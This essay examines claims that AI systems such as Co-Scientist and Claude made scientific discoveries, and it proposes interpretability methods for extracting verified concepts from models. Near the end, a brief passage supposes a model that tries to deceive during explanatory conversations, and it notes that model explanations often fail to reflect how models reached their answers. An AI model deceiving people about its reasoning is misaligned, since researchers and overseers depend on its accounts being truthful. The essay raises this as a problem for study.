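*Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which agents based on Google's language model Gemini propose hypotheses, criticise them and rank them in a tournament. Google and a group at Imperial College London first reported the system's best-known success, on a question in microbiology, in 2025.

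Phages are viruses that infect bacteria. A typical phage has a head that holds its DNA and a tail that attaches to a bacterium. Each tail fits only certain bacteria. Some stretches of DNA, known as cf-PICIs, spread between bacteria by making their own heads, but they need a tail from elsewhere. José Penadés and his colleagues at Imperial wanted to know how the same cf-PICIs reach different species, which matters because cf-PICIs can carry genes for antibiotic resistance. They had confirmed in the laboratory, but not yet published, that cf-PICIs use tails from many different phages.

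Imperial College London's *Google's AI co-scientist could enhance research, say Imperial researchers* reports that the group had been thinking about the topic for more than ten years. Co-Scientist produced its hypotheses in two days, and the one it ranked first matched the group's unpublished result. *AI mirrors experimental science to uncover a novel mechanism of gene transfer* examines Co-Scientist's five highest-ranked hypotheses and reports that some of the others led to new research in the group's laboratories.

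Gottweis and colleagues say that the system had "only minimal background information", but this included a 2023 paper in which Penadés's group had already reported that cf-PICIs steal phage tails. The group thought at the time that cf-PICIs could take tails only from a phage infecting the same cell, and later discovered that they can also pick up loose tails outside the cell. Co-Scientist may have reached the answer because it did not account for the supposed restriction that had held the researchers back. Penadés said that everything the system needed had already been published in separate pieces, and that the system had put them together.

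The match is good evidence that a language model can combine published findings into a correct but unpublished hypothesis. It can't show that the model knows more than experts, because the experts had the answer first. It's also only one question, and a system that gets a quarter of such questions right would have had a 25% chance of the same result. Testing the model on twenty unpublished results and reporting its score on all of them would be far more informative.

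### An enzyme system with no known function

Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on September 23 that the company's agents had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of phages. CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists first noticed as an odd row of repeated DNA and later turned into a tool for editing genes. In *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues had Claude look for unusual reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA.

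About 950 agents searched 1.9 billion clusters of proteins for 21 hours. According to Perfil's *Claude encontró una estructura genética de función desconocida en ciertos virus*, they gathered more than 200,000 possible reverse transcriptases, picked about 3,500 candidate systems and narrowed these to around twenty. An agent found that one of the genes was next to a row of repeats, each about 200 DNA letters long, and a second gene of unknown function. Anthropic named the combination ART.

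Biologists already knew about the enzyme. Infobae's *Una IA encontró algo nuevo dentro de un virus* (2026) traces it to a 2021 paper on a phage called MarsHill. That paper identified the enzyme and proposed an RNA to go with it, but didn't describe the repeats or the second gene. Anthropic bases its claim to novelty on those two features.

Anthropic's scientists then checked data from a 2022 experiment, in which other researchers had recorded the RNA that a related phage produces during an infection, and found many small RNA molecules from the repeats. They also put the repeats into the bacterium *Escherichia coli* and found similar molecules. Both results show that cells copy the repeats into RNA. Perfil notes that the team hasn't shown that the supposed enzyme works as one, or that it uses this RNA. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told the UN Security Council that ART "may constitute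 a new gene editing mechanism", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*. No experiment has tested that yet.

Days later, Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his group had been studying the same system for four years. The Insider's *«Открытые» ИИ Anthropic ферменты биолог Марио Родригес Местре четыре года изучал* reports his account, which first appeared in the New York Times. Mestre says that he found the enzymes in 2022 and that his group identified the RNA molecules more than a year before Anthropic's announcement, using the same 2022 data. He had also uploaded drafts of his dissertation and manuscripts to Claude. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier publication describing the system, that Claude hadn't trained on users' conversations and that its biology team had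 no access to them.

Mestre told CNN, in a report carried by Scripps News, that he can't show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more likely that the search involved more prior knowledge and human direction than the phrase "autonomous discovery" suggests. Ilya Finkelstein, a biologist at the University of Texas at Austin, makes a similar point. Four of the paper's six authors are senior molecular biologists, and the lead author used to work in the lab of Jennifer Doudna, who shared a Nobel Prize for CRISPR.

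If Mestre's account is accurate, experts had found the system before Claude did, so Claude's finding didn't go beyond what experts knew, even if none of his drafts reached the model. A literature search couldn't have revealed this, because his group hadn't published the result.

One of Anthropic's own tests helps show where the finding came from. Infobae reports that the company gave seven of its models the same DNA sequences and asked them to describe the system. When the DNA was in the prompt, the four most capable models found the repeats in at least 90% of attempts. When it was in files the models could analyse with software, one model's rate fell to 32%, and in 39% of those attempts it never read a stretch long enough to contain two repeats. A model that remembered the repeats from someone's dissertation should have mentioned them either way, so the drop suggests that the models found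 them by reading the DNA. But the models were given the right sequences, so the test doesn't show why the agents settled on this enzyme out of more than 200,000.

It also suggests that the repeats weren't hard to see. The genome had been public for five years, and apparently few people had looked closely at that part of it. Finkelstein describes AI as good at finding needles in haystacks and less suited to an "imaginative breakthrough". Finding ART took a lot of patient reading, which is valuable, but there's little sign that it required a concept biologists lack.

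### When the measurement is misread

In November 2023, researchers in Berkeley, California, reported in *Nature* that A-Lab, a robotic laboratory that mixes and bakes powders to make new materials, had made 41 of 58 target materials in 17 days. The targets came from physics calculations, and models trained on published recipes suggested how to make them. A program judged most of the results by analysing how each powder scattered X-rays.

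A crystal scatters X-rays into a set of peaks that depends on how its atoms are arranged. Suppose a calculation predicts a new compound in which two metals, A and B, occupy alternate places in the crystal. Chemists may already know a material with the same ingredients in which A and B share those places at random. The two materials have nearly the same main peaks, but the ordered one also has weak extra peaks because its pattern repeats over twice the distance. If researchers match the main peaks and ignore the absence of the weak ones, they will mistake the known material for the new compound.

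In 2024, the chemists Leslie Schoop and Robert Palgrave and their colleagues examined A-Lab's products one by one. They concluded that the laboratory hadn't discovered any new materials, and that about two-thirds of the claimed successes were probably already-known, disordered versions of the predicted compounds. Gerbrand Ceder, who led the A-Lab project, defended it as a demonstration of what an autonomous laboratory could do, but accepted that a person could analyse the X-ray data better.

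The mistake was in interpreting the measurements, where an automated verifier accepted results that specialists would have questioned. The robot did make the powders, and nobody disputes that the X-ray machine worked. A laboratory can test for this kind of mistake by running its program on unlabeled samples, some ordered and some disordered. This test becomes more important as machines run more experiments without anyone looking at the data.

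### Why an experiment is a weaker check than a proof

Lean accepts a proof only if the conclusion follows from the axioms. An experiment never tests a hypothesis so directly, because scientists also have to assume that the instruments work, that the sample is what they think it is and that nothing else is producing the effect. The physicist and philosopher Pierre Duhem made this point in 1906. If a hypothesis *H* and the auxiliary assumptions *A* together predict a result that doesn't appear, then either *H* or something in *A* is false, but you can't tell which from the experiment.

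Anthropic's second biological result concerns vaults, hollow protein particles that biologists discovered in 1986. A human cell contains thousands of them. According to Qubit's *Az Anthropic mesterséges intelligenciája nekilátott megfejteni a sejtek egyik legnagyobb rejtélyét* (2026), Claude helped search 15 billion proteins for relatives of the main vault protein and found candidates in bacteria, in single-celled organisms called archaea, and in phages. The scientists put 44 of the candidates' genes into *E. coli*. They could purify protein from 15 of these, and seven of those proteins assembled into vault-like particles visible under an electron microscope.

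The other 29 genes are little or no evidence against Claude's hypothesis, because *E. coli* often fails to fold proteins from other organisms properly and may not have made usable protein from these genes. Interpreting the seven successes also requires assuming that proteins that assemble in *E. coli* would assemble in nature. That assumption may be wrong, because *E. coli* makes far more of an added protein than most organisms would, and crowding may make proteins assemble that never do so in nature. To show that a phage makes vaults, researchers have to find them during a real infection.

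Experiments also need controls, comparisons that show whether an effect is specific to the thing under study. Gottweis and colleagues tested KIRA6, a compound Co-Scientist had suggested for acute myeloid leukaemia, on four leukaemia cell lines and one line of other blood cells. The table gives the concentration that produced half the maximum effect, so a lower number means the compound is more potent.

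| Cell line | Type | Concentration of KIRA6 (nM) |
|---|---|---|
| KG-1a | Leukaemia | 10 |
| NOMO-1 | Leukaemia | 144 |
| HL-60 | Leukaemia | 870 |
| MOLM-13 | Leukaemia | 1,750 |
| TK6 | Not leukaemia | 180 |

Gottweis and colleagues emphasise the 18-fold gap between KG-1a and the control cells. But HL-60 and MOLM-13 are less sensitive than the control cells, so a dose high enough to stop those leukaemia cells would harm the control cells even more. A laboratory could therefore have reported a promising drug or dropped it, depending on whether it tested only KG-1a or only MOLM-13. The comparison also uses a single control line to represent all the healthy tissue in a patient's body.

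Some measurements go wrong. Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) tested proteins that Claude had designed to stick to particular targets. It left out one of the sixteen targets because that target protein clumped together and stuck to things indiscriminately. A design may appear to work on such a target only because the target sticks to everything.

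Repeating an experiment in another laboratory catches many of these problems, though not an assumption that both laboratories share. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which finished in 2021, repeated 50 experiments from 23 well-known papers. When the original experiment had found a positive effect, the effect in the repeat was typically 85% smaller. Gottweis and colleagues report three repeats of their drug tests in the same laboratory, which show that the measurement is steady but not that another group with its own cells and supplies would get the same answer.

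### From a dish to a patient

A drug that stops leukaemia cells growing in a dish may not help patients. Binimetinib, a skin cancer drug, was one of Co-Scientist's best laboratory results. It worked on three of the four leukaemia cell lines at concentrations as low as 2 nM. But in an earlier clinical trial, binimetinib alone had done little for patients with relapsed or resistant leukaemia.

Co-Scientist suggested giving binimetinib to newly diagnosed patients instead, before they had received other treatments. That may be a good idea, but the cell experiments don't test it, because cells in a dish have no treatment history, liver or immune system. Gottweis and colleagues say that strong results in the laboratory don't guarantee success in patients. Researchers who count binimetinib as a confirmed hypothesis should specify that the experiments confirmed a claim about cells.

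### What a hit rate means

The share of a model's suggestions that work in the laboratory is its hit rate. These are the figures from Google's and Anthropic's projects.

| Project | Tested | Worked | What counted as working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leukaemia drugs, first round | 5 | 3 | Stopped leukaemia cells growing |
| Leukaemia drugs, second round | 3 | 1 | Stopped leukaemia cells growing |
| Targets for liver scarring | 3 | 2 | A drug reduced scarring in lab-grown liver tissue |
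| Vault proteins | 44 | 7 | Formed vault-like particles |
| Designed proteins | 1,320 | 354 | Stuck to the target |

A hit rate means little without the full list of what the laboratory tested. Seven vault proteins out of 44 is a hit rate of 16%, but seven out of the 15 that the scientists could purify is 47%. As with open problems in mathematics, unreported failures make the successes look better than they are. If a laboratory tests 40 useless drugs with a method that wrongly passes 5% of them, there is an 87% chance that at least one will seem to work.

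In the first leukaemia round, oncologists picked the five drugs to test from Co-Scientist's 30 highest-ranked suggestions. The three successes therefore reflect the oncologists' judgement as well as the model's ranking. They might have done equally well choosing from a list of approved drugs without help from AI.

To find out, researchers would have to test drugs chosen by experts alone alongside drugs chosen by the model, without telling the laboratory which were which. If the model's true hit rate were 60% and the experts' were 40%, researchers would need about 95 drugs in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With only five in each group, they would usually miss it.

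Gottweis and colleagues compared Co-Scientist's hypotheses with experts' best guesses on 15 research goals, and Co-Scientist's hypotheses got higher ratings. But the ratings came from the system's own automated tournament, not from experiments. Human experts later ranked the output of four AI systems on 11 of the goals, from 1 for the best to 4 for the worst. Co-Scientist had the best average rank, 2.36, but random ranking would give an average of 2.5, so a lead of that size could easily be luck.

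Anthropic's protein designs provide the best laboratory comparison between Claude and people. Designing a small protein that binds to a chosen target is an early step in making some drugs. Two outside companies, Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience, made and tested Claude's designs, and Claude succeeded on 14 of the 15 targets with usable results. Adaptyv Bio had previously run an open competition for one of these targets, a protein called RBX1. About nine of the 245 competition designs (3.7%) bound to it, compared with about 12 of Claude's 30 (40%) in the best setup. Claude's highest-ranked design also bound more tightly than the competition's winner.

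Chance can't explain a gap that large, but the two sides didn't work under the same conditions. Claude could use up to 2,500 hours on powerful H100 chips for each target, and it had internet access after other people had worked on RBX1. Anthropic added two targets from more recent competitions so that Claude couldn't draw on recorded successes. An open competition also attracts entrants whose ability varies widely, so its average result is easier to beat than that of a team of specialists.

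Claude also had help designing the proteins. It ran public programs that specialists use too, chose among their outputs and refined them over many rounds. As with AlphaEvolve, a fair test of what the model adds would give a simple script the same tools and computing time and compare the results. Until someone runs that test, the result shows that Claude uses these tools very well, perhaps better than most people, but it isn't evidence that Claude understands something about proteins that specialists don't.

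### Fast sciences and slow ones

Laboratories can check some claims almost as quickly as programmers run tests. A chemist can measure a compound's purity with an instrument in about ten minutes, though in Anthropic's example the contract laboratory took four days to deliver its full report. A-Lab processed more than three materials a day. Claude designed proteins for 13 targets in 48 hours, and the laboratory tests took weeks. Chemistry, materials science and the molecular biology of bacteria are therefore the best fields of experimental science in which to look for superhuman knowledge, because researchers can test hundreds of claims and report every failure.

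AI can also shorten some laboratory work. In the vault project, Claude helped cut the time needed to purify the particles from three days to 90 minutes, and it built a structural model from microscope images in 34 hours instead of several weeks, according to *Claude нашёл загадочные клеточные структуры у бактерий и вирусов* (2026). Some of Claude's other ideas led to useless experiments. People still did the physical work, and Yuval Elani of Imperial College London told CNN that robots aren't close to handling the fiddly one-off tasks that a good student does almost by instinct.

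In medicine and ecology, models could soon produce plausible hypotheses far faster than anyone can test them. A clinical trial can take years, and more computing power doesn't make patients respond any faster. To test a claim about how a forest responds to drought, ecologists may have to wait for a drought, and there may be only one forest of that kind.

Some claims concern the past, so nobody can run the experiment. For example, biologists still don't know what particles called vaults do, forty years after discovering them, and they can't observe when vaults first appeared. The discovery of vault-like particles from bacterial and phage genes supports the idea that vaults appeared early in the history of life, but the genes may instead have spread between species much later. Biologists can compare what each account predicts about genomes that nobody has sequenced yet.

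## Using verified results to find the concept inside the model

A proof checker or an experiment can confirm that a model's answer is right, but not show what in the model produced it. The chess researchers got clues about this from AlphaZero's search tree. Language models have no such tree, but they can attempt a problem many times, and a verifier can sort the attempts into passes and failures. If the model's activations differ consistently between the two groups, the difference may represent the concept that let the model succeed.

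A verifier's result is more trustworthy than AlphaZero's preferences, because those preferences came from the program's own value estimates. But it is also less detailed, since most verifiers check only the finished answer, while AlphaZero's search tree compares individual moves. A proof attempt may run to 50,000 tokens, and passing the verifier doesn't show which of them mattered.

### A procedure for language models

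No published study seems to have used verified answers to find a new concept that people could learn. Adapting the chess method to do this would take five steps.

1. Sample many attempts at each of a set of problems, and record the model's activations throughout.
2. Run the verifier on every attempt and label it a pass or a failure.
3. Look for a direction in the activations that separates passes from failures at the same problem.
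4. Discard the direction if the activations that human-written text produces can account for it equally well.
5. Amplify the direction and see whether the model passes more often on new problems. Then teach the concept to another model or a person, and test them on new problems too.

The simplest direction for step 3 is the difference between two averages:

*v* = (average activations in passes) − (average activations in failures).

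To amplify it, researchers add a multiple of *v* to the activations while the model works, which they call steering.

Finding a direction in the activations that separates passes from failures is easy, and by itself it is weak evidence that the direction represents the concept. If each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers and there are only 200 attempts, some direction will almost certainly separate the two groups perfectly, even if the researchers assigned the labels by tossing a coin, because there are far more numbers to adjust than attempts to fit. The problem is worse with physical tests, which yield few examples. *RoboIRS* (2026) describes steering robots with directions taken from at most ten successful and ten failed runs per task, a compromise between reducing this problem and limiting the effort of collecting more runs.

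Researchers can first check whether the method recovers concepts they already know. Schut and colleagues did this with labelled chess concepts. On positions held back for testing, their inequalities held about 99% of the time for concepts about which pieces were on the board, 92% for a set of strategic themes and 76% for concepts from the chess engine Stockfish. Ten labelled positions were often enough for the concepts about pieces. A similar test for language models could use problems that can be solved with a trick mathematicians know well.

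### Twelve passes in 200 attempts

Suppose a model makes 200 attempts at a hard problem and 12 of them pass (6%). Researchers find a direction, amplify it and run 200 new attempts, of which 30 pass (15%). The standard error of the difference is

√(0.06 × 0.94/200 + 0.15 × 0.85/200) ≈ 0.03,

so the gain of nine percentage points is about three standard errors. Luck would rarely produce that if the researchers tried only one direction. If they tried 100 independent combinations of layer and strength and reported the best, there would be about a 13% chance of a gain that large even if none of them had any effect.

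A bigger worry is that passes and failures may differ in ways that have little to do with a concept. Suppose 60 of the original attempts were long and 9 of them passed (15%), while only 3 of the 140 short attempts passed (2%). A direction that just made every attempt long would then raise the pass rate to 15%, or 30 out of 200. This would explain the whole gain, and the researchers would have learned only that working longer helps.

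To rule this out, researchers should compare long passes with long failures, and also match the attempts for effort and confidence. They should also ask the unsteered model to work for longer. If that also produces 30 passes, steering with the direction does no better than a plain instruction.

The test also needs new problems, because the direction may encode only the answer to the first one.

### What steering has found so far

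The closest existing work is *COMPASS* (Dutta, Thopalli and Narayanaswamy, 2026), which covers grading, finding a direction and steering. The researchers gave three small models short mathematics problems and told them to answer without showing any working. They ran each problem once, graded the answers, and compared the activations for problems the model got right with those for problems it got wrong. They read the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything.

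This gave a direction for each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. The team steered only eight heads, chosen because they pushed the model's first word towards the openings of correct answers. These are the results on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems.

| Model | Answer only | Steered | Asked to show its working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 83.7% | 83.4% |
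| Qwen3-4B | 76.2% | 89.8% | 92.3% |
| Gemma4-12B | 49.4% | 88.0% | 96.1% |

The gains in the table average 23 points, although the abstract gives 16. The choice of direction mattered, since Llama's accuracy in one test was 65.0% without steering and 46.8% with the direction reversed. The directions also helped on problem sets that the team hadn't used to find them, though Llama improved by only 1.2 points on one harder set.

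Steering along this direction simply made the models show their working. They tended to begin with "To" and write out a short derivation, using roughly one and a half to two times as many tokens. Llama did about as well without steering when asked to show its working.

Because each model attempted each problem only once, the direction may also reflect how easy the problems were. Comparing repeated attempts at the same problem would remove differences in difficulty. But the activations at the end of the prompt are the same for every attempt, so researchers would have to use activations from while the model is working on the problem.

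Sinii, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Small Vectors, Big Effects*, got a similar result with a different method. They trained a single vector, using a mathematics verifier's results as the reward, and added it to the last layer of the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The vector produced more than half the improvement of full training, mainly by making the model start its answers with "To". Adding that word to the prompt, without the vector, recovered about three-quarters of the gain. A search guided by a verifier finds whatever raises the pass rate most easily, which need not be something people don't know.

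When a model already writes out its working, steering may help much less. In *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a tiny model on a version of the numbers game Countdown, in which players combine six numbers to reach a target. The model writes down every calculation and backtracks at dead ends. By the end of an attempt, simple classifiers could predict from its activations whether the final answer would be right. Their AUROC, the chance of ranking a random success above a random failure, was about 0.94, where 0.5 is guessing.

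Steering along these directions hardly helped. Nwadike and colleagues tried three ways of finding a direction, and varied the position, component and strength of the steering. In one of the better results on 256 problems, steering corrected five answers and spoiled three. The directions evidently reflect how the search is going but have little influence on it.

The model has three million parameters, over a thousand times fewer than the models Dutta and colleagues used, so the result may not carry over to larger ones. Still, it's a reason not to assume that a direction that predicts success also causes it.

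Researchers could save effort by checking, before they try steering, whether the differences within individual pairs point in roughly the same direction as their average. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) reports that steering works better when they do. If the differences point in many different directions, the average describes none of them well.

### Finding the step that mattered

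AlphaZero's search tree shows the move at which a good line splits from a bad one. Researchers could build something similar for language models by stopping an attempt partway and sampling continuations. Suppose 4 of 100 continuations pass if the model restarts after the eleventh sentence of a proof, and 38 of 100 pass if it restarts after the twelfth. Something in the twelfth sentence made the difference, so the researchers can compare it with other sentences the model might have written after the same first eleven.

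This provides the matched pairs that the chess method relied on, with real verdicts in place of value estimates. Checking 50 points in one attempt with 100 continuations each takes 5,000 continuations, which would cost $500,000 at $100 each. If the pass rate rises in a single jump, the researchers could find the jump by repeatedly halving the interval, which would take about six points and cost $60,000.

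Differences between successful and failed attempts that appear late may be effects of success rather than causes. *Identifying and Transferring Reasoning-Critical Neurons* (2026) found that successful and failed attempts at problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, diverged mainly in the middle and later stages. By then, a model on the right track may differ only because it is close to finishing.

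Nwadike and colleagues could label every step in their game, because a program can work out whether the target is still reachable. This let them compare the direction for "this step keeps a solution possible" with the direction for "the final answer will be right". Even in the attention heads, where the two directions were closest, they were typically about 60 degrees apart. Checking only the final answer is therefore a poor substitute for checking each step.

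Lean can help a little here. It checks that each step of a proof is valid, but a valid step may not help prove the theorem. Once the proof is complete, researchers can trace which of the model's earlier lemmas (small theorems it proved along the way) the final theorem depends on, and label those as successes and the rest as failures. These labels would be imperfect, because an unused lemma may still have suggested the right idea.

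### What each kind of check offers

| Check | What it labels | Noise in each label | Number of examples | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proofs in Lean | The whole proof, and to some extent its lemmas | Almost none, if the statement is faithful | As many as the budget allows, but few passes on open problems | Usually seconds or minutes |
| Tests and scores for code | The whole program, with a separate result for each test | Low, though some wrong programs pass | Thousands or more | Usually seconds or minutes |
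| Resolved forecasts | Only the final probability | Very high | Hundreds of questions | Days to decades |
| Experiments | Only the final prediction or design | Moderate | Usually tens, sometimes over a thousand | Usually weeks or longer |

Proofs and code are the best places to start. With open problems, it is hard to get enough passes and failures on the same problem. Astra solved Erdős problems 74 and 126 every time and never solved most of the others, so none of these provides both passes and failures to compare. Problem 1 is more useful because Astra solved it in two of four attempts, but at that rate 12 passes would take about 24 attempts, at hundreds of dollars each. Researchers could get many more examples from easier problems, but those are less likely to need a concept that experts lack.

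Forecasts produce the least reliable labels. Suppose the true chance of an event is 60%, and a model gives 60% in one attempt and 80% in another. The 80% forecast scores better if the event happens, so the worse attempt will be labelled as better 60% of the time. Running the model again doesn't help, because every attempt at the question is scored against the same outcome.

Experiments fall in between. Claude's protein designs would give researchers plenty of successes and failures to compare. But Claude used specialist design programs, so some of the difference between successful and failed designs may come from those programs and not show up in Claude's activations.

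Most claims have no available check, so methods that work without one are attractive. *Unsupervised Methods for Concept Discovery in AlphaZero*, a short forum post, compares the chess method with earlier work by Collin Burns and colleagues, who, without using labels, found directions in language models that correlate with truth. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a related method that reached 80% accuracy on a task where human annotators reached about 60%, matching a model that had the correct labels.

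The same work includes a test designed to make the method fail. The researchers defined the better poem as the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to pick the better poem. The method failed because the model's concept of a good poem had no connection to the sun. Label-free methods find concepts that are already prominent in the model for the task, and a superhuman concept may not be. Researchers would also need some verified answers to know that what they had found was right.

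### Features in protein and genome models

The closest examples of interpretability leading to a scientific claim come from models that biologists train on proteins or DNA. Unlike chatbots, these models are trained mostly on measurements rather than human writing, so they more plausibly contain something nobody has described.

*InterPLM* (2024) applied sparse autoencoders to a protein language model. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to express activations as a combination of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. The paper compared thousands of these features with Swiss-Prot, a database where biologists annotate proteins with what is known about them. Sometimes a feature was active on a protein that lacked the expected annotation, often because the database was incomplete.

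That is useful, but an annotation missing from a database is weak evidence that nobody knew it, since a specialist might have supplied it at a glance. The researchers could also check only features that matched existing categories this way, so the comparison could reveal a new instance of a known concept more easily than a new concept.

In a study of Alzheimer's disease, the interpretability company Goodfire and the biology company Prima Mente examined Pleiades, a seven-billion-parameter model that Prima Mente had trained on DNA sequences and on methylation, chemical marks that affect how cells use DNA. A classifier built on Pleiades could detect Alzheimer's from DNA fragments in blood. The samples came from 81 people, about half of whom had a diagnosis.

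Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* reports that nine features, all tracking fragment length, accounted for most of the classifier's performance. The researchers had expected methylation to matter most, because earlier studies had linked it to the disease. They then built a much simpler classifier using only fragment lengths and tested it on 25 people from a different study.

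| Information used | AUROC on the 25 people | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell types | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

This resembles the proposed procedure in most respects. Diagnoses supplied the labels, the features showed what the model relied on, and a simple, understandable rule worked on new cases. The classifier also did no better than chance on Parkinson's disease, which suggests that it hadn't merely learned to detect brain damage in general.

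But the evidence is thin. The intervals overlap too much to establish that fragment length works better than methylation. The researchers chose the simple classifier's 11 measurements from 2,478 candidates using data from only 81 people, which makes chance patterns likely, though the second group offers some protection. Goodfire acknowledges that fragment length may reflect how the samples were collected rather than the disease. The labels are clinical diagnoses, which are expert judgements and sometimes wrong.

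Fragment length is also not a new concept, since cancer researchers already use it, but its connection with Alzheimer's may be new. For now, "promising hypothesis" is a more accurate description of this result, although Goodfire's *Life Sciences* calls it the first major finding in the natural sciences from reverse-engineering a foundation model (a large model that researchers can adapt to many tasks). Testing the same 11 measurements on several hundred new people would do much to settle whether the connection is real.

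The company has also published predictions, with explanations, for all 4.2 million genetic variants in ClinVar, a public archive that links variants to disease. For variants whose effects are still unknown, the predictions serve as forecasts that later evidence can confirm or refute.

### Teaching the concept

After steering shows that a direction affects one model, researchers can test whether the idea is useful to other models by teaching it to a student model. They could select passing attempts in which the direction is strongly active, train the student on them, and run the verifier on its answers to new problems. They should also train a second student on equally good passing attempts in which the direction is not active. Without that comparison, they couldn't tell whether the first student improved because it learned the idea or simply because it saw more correct answers.

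Copying the vector into another model is a weaker test. Sinii and colleagues found that vectors trained in one model often worked in closely related models. In one case, the copied vectors gave the second model 94% of the gain it got from its own, but in another they made the second model worse. Copying works only when the two models have compatible internal structures, so a person can't learn a concept this way.

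Tests on people need a control group, which the chess study lacked. Suppose ordinary practice raises experts' scores from 25% to 35%, while practice with the concept raises them to 45%. Detecting the difference with 80% power would take about 370 answers in each group, or 31 people answering 12 questions each. The two groups together would need 62 specialists, which is more than some branches of mathematics have.

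Teaching in words also requires a good description of the concept, and automatic descriptions are often bad. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, recount a project in which GPT-4 described all 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, an older model. When another model used these descriptions to predict how active each neuron would be, only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8, where 1 is best. Models also tend to write overly broad descriptions. People have no name for a concept they lack, so describing it with the nearest familiar word could easily hide what is new about it.

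*Large Language Models Can Explain Experts Better Than Experts Themselves* (2026) reports that models could study experts' decisions and describe know-how that the experts struggled to express. These descriptions narrowed the gap between novices' and experts' scores more than the experts' own explanations did. The experts in this study already had the knowledge, but a similar approach could work on a model's passes and failures.

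The model could also teach people itself, which Kim and colleagues call agentic interpretability. Over a long conversation, the model estimates what the person knows and adapts its explanations, while the person learns how the model works. The idea draws on the psychologist Lev Vygotsky, who argued that people learn best from tasks slightly too hard for them to do alone. In one imagined example, a chess-playing language model introduces a concept called "super_chess_37", sets puzzles at the player's level and answers questions.

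The invented name comes from neologism learning, a technique in which researchers add a new word to a model's vocabulary. The word can stand for something that no existing word captures, such as the model's own notion of a good answer, which may differ from a person's. Researchers could use a verifier to train the vector for a new word, such as "blick", so that a model asked for a "blick proof" is more likely to write one that passes. They could then ask the model to define the word, and give the definition to a second model that has never seen the word. If the second model passes more often on new problems, the definition conveys at least part of the concept.

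All this assumes that the model cooperates. Kim and colleagues accept that conversation may be unsuitable for a model that tries to deceive, and recommend inspecting such a model's internals. They also suggest combining the two approaches by changing a model's activations while it explains itself, which would make it harder for the model to keep a false account consistent. An honest model may also be wrong about why it succeeded.

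Conversations are hard to compare because each person asks different questions, but a verifier can score people's work on new problems regardless of what they asked the model. If their scores rise by more than a control group's, they have learned something useful, even if the model's account of its own workings was wrong.

### Where else the knowledge might be

The search for a single direction may fail because the model's knowledge is a combination of many familiar concepts. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Component Analysis*, prove that under certain assumptions a model's activations are approximately

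**A** × (log-probabilities of the concepts, given the text) + **b**,

where **A** is a grid of numbers that mixes the concepts together and **b** is a constant. Recovering the individual concepts means undoing the mixture, and many different sets of concepts could have produced the same activations. One analysis might describe a direction as a single new concept, and another as three old ones. Liu and colleagues also define concepts as things people can interpret, so their theory doesn't cover a concept that people lack.

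This creates a problem for step 4. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, any 4,096 independent directions can be combined to make every other direction. Human writing is so varied that its activations can probably be combined to make nearly every direction, so removing all of those would leave almost nothing. The chess method's novelty filter avoided this by comparing equal numbers of directions from AlphaZero's games and from human games. A language-model version could compare the model's verified solutions with human solutions to similar problems.

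A combination of familiar concepts can still count as knowledge beyond experts. Researchers can test for one by amplifying those concepts together and checking whether the pass rate rises as much as it did with the original direction. If it does, they can describe the combination in existing words, which makes it easier to teach.

Feldhus and Kopf raise a more basic doubt, that a model probably can't represent a concept absent from its training data. This doubt applies less to models also trained on a verifier's verdicts, because that training can reward methods no human has used. Human text may also contain patterns that none of its authors noticed.

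The knowledge may also be nonlinear, so that no single direction captures it. Nwadike and colleagues suggest this as a reason their steering failed. Researchers can look for curves and other shapes, but these are even more likely to fit a small sample by accident, so they would need more passes. A curved representation can still yield a simple measurement, as it did in Pleiades, where fragment length follows a U-shaped curve. Teaching by example avoids the problem, because the student only has to learn from the solutions.

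Finally, the crucial idea may be stated plainly in the written reasoning, since a model that works for 15 hours on a proof writes down a great deal. To test this, researchers could give the first half of a successful attempt to a different model. If that model can finish the proof from the text but can't from scratch, the text contains the idea and there is little need to search the activations.

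This test takes little effort, so it makes sense to try it first. It would show that an idea is in the text, but not why the model thought of it, which is often what mathematicians want to know about a surprising proof. The written reasoning may not reveal the cause either. Feldhus and Kopf cite several studies in which models' explanations didn't reliably reflect how the models reached their answers. Looking for the cause requires access to the activations, and OpenAI hasn't released the weights of the models behind its mathematical results, so for now only the company can look for it.
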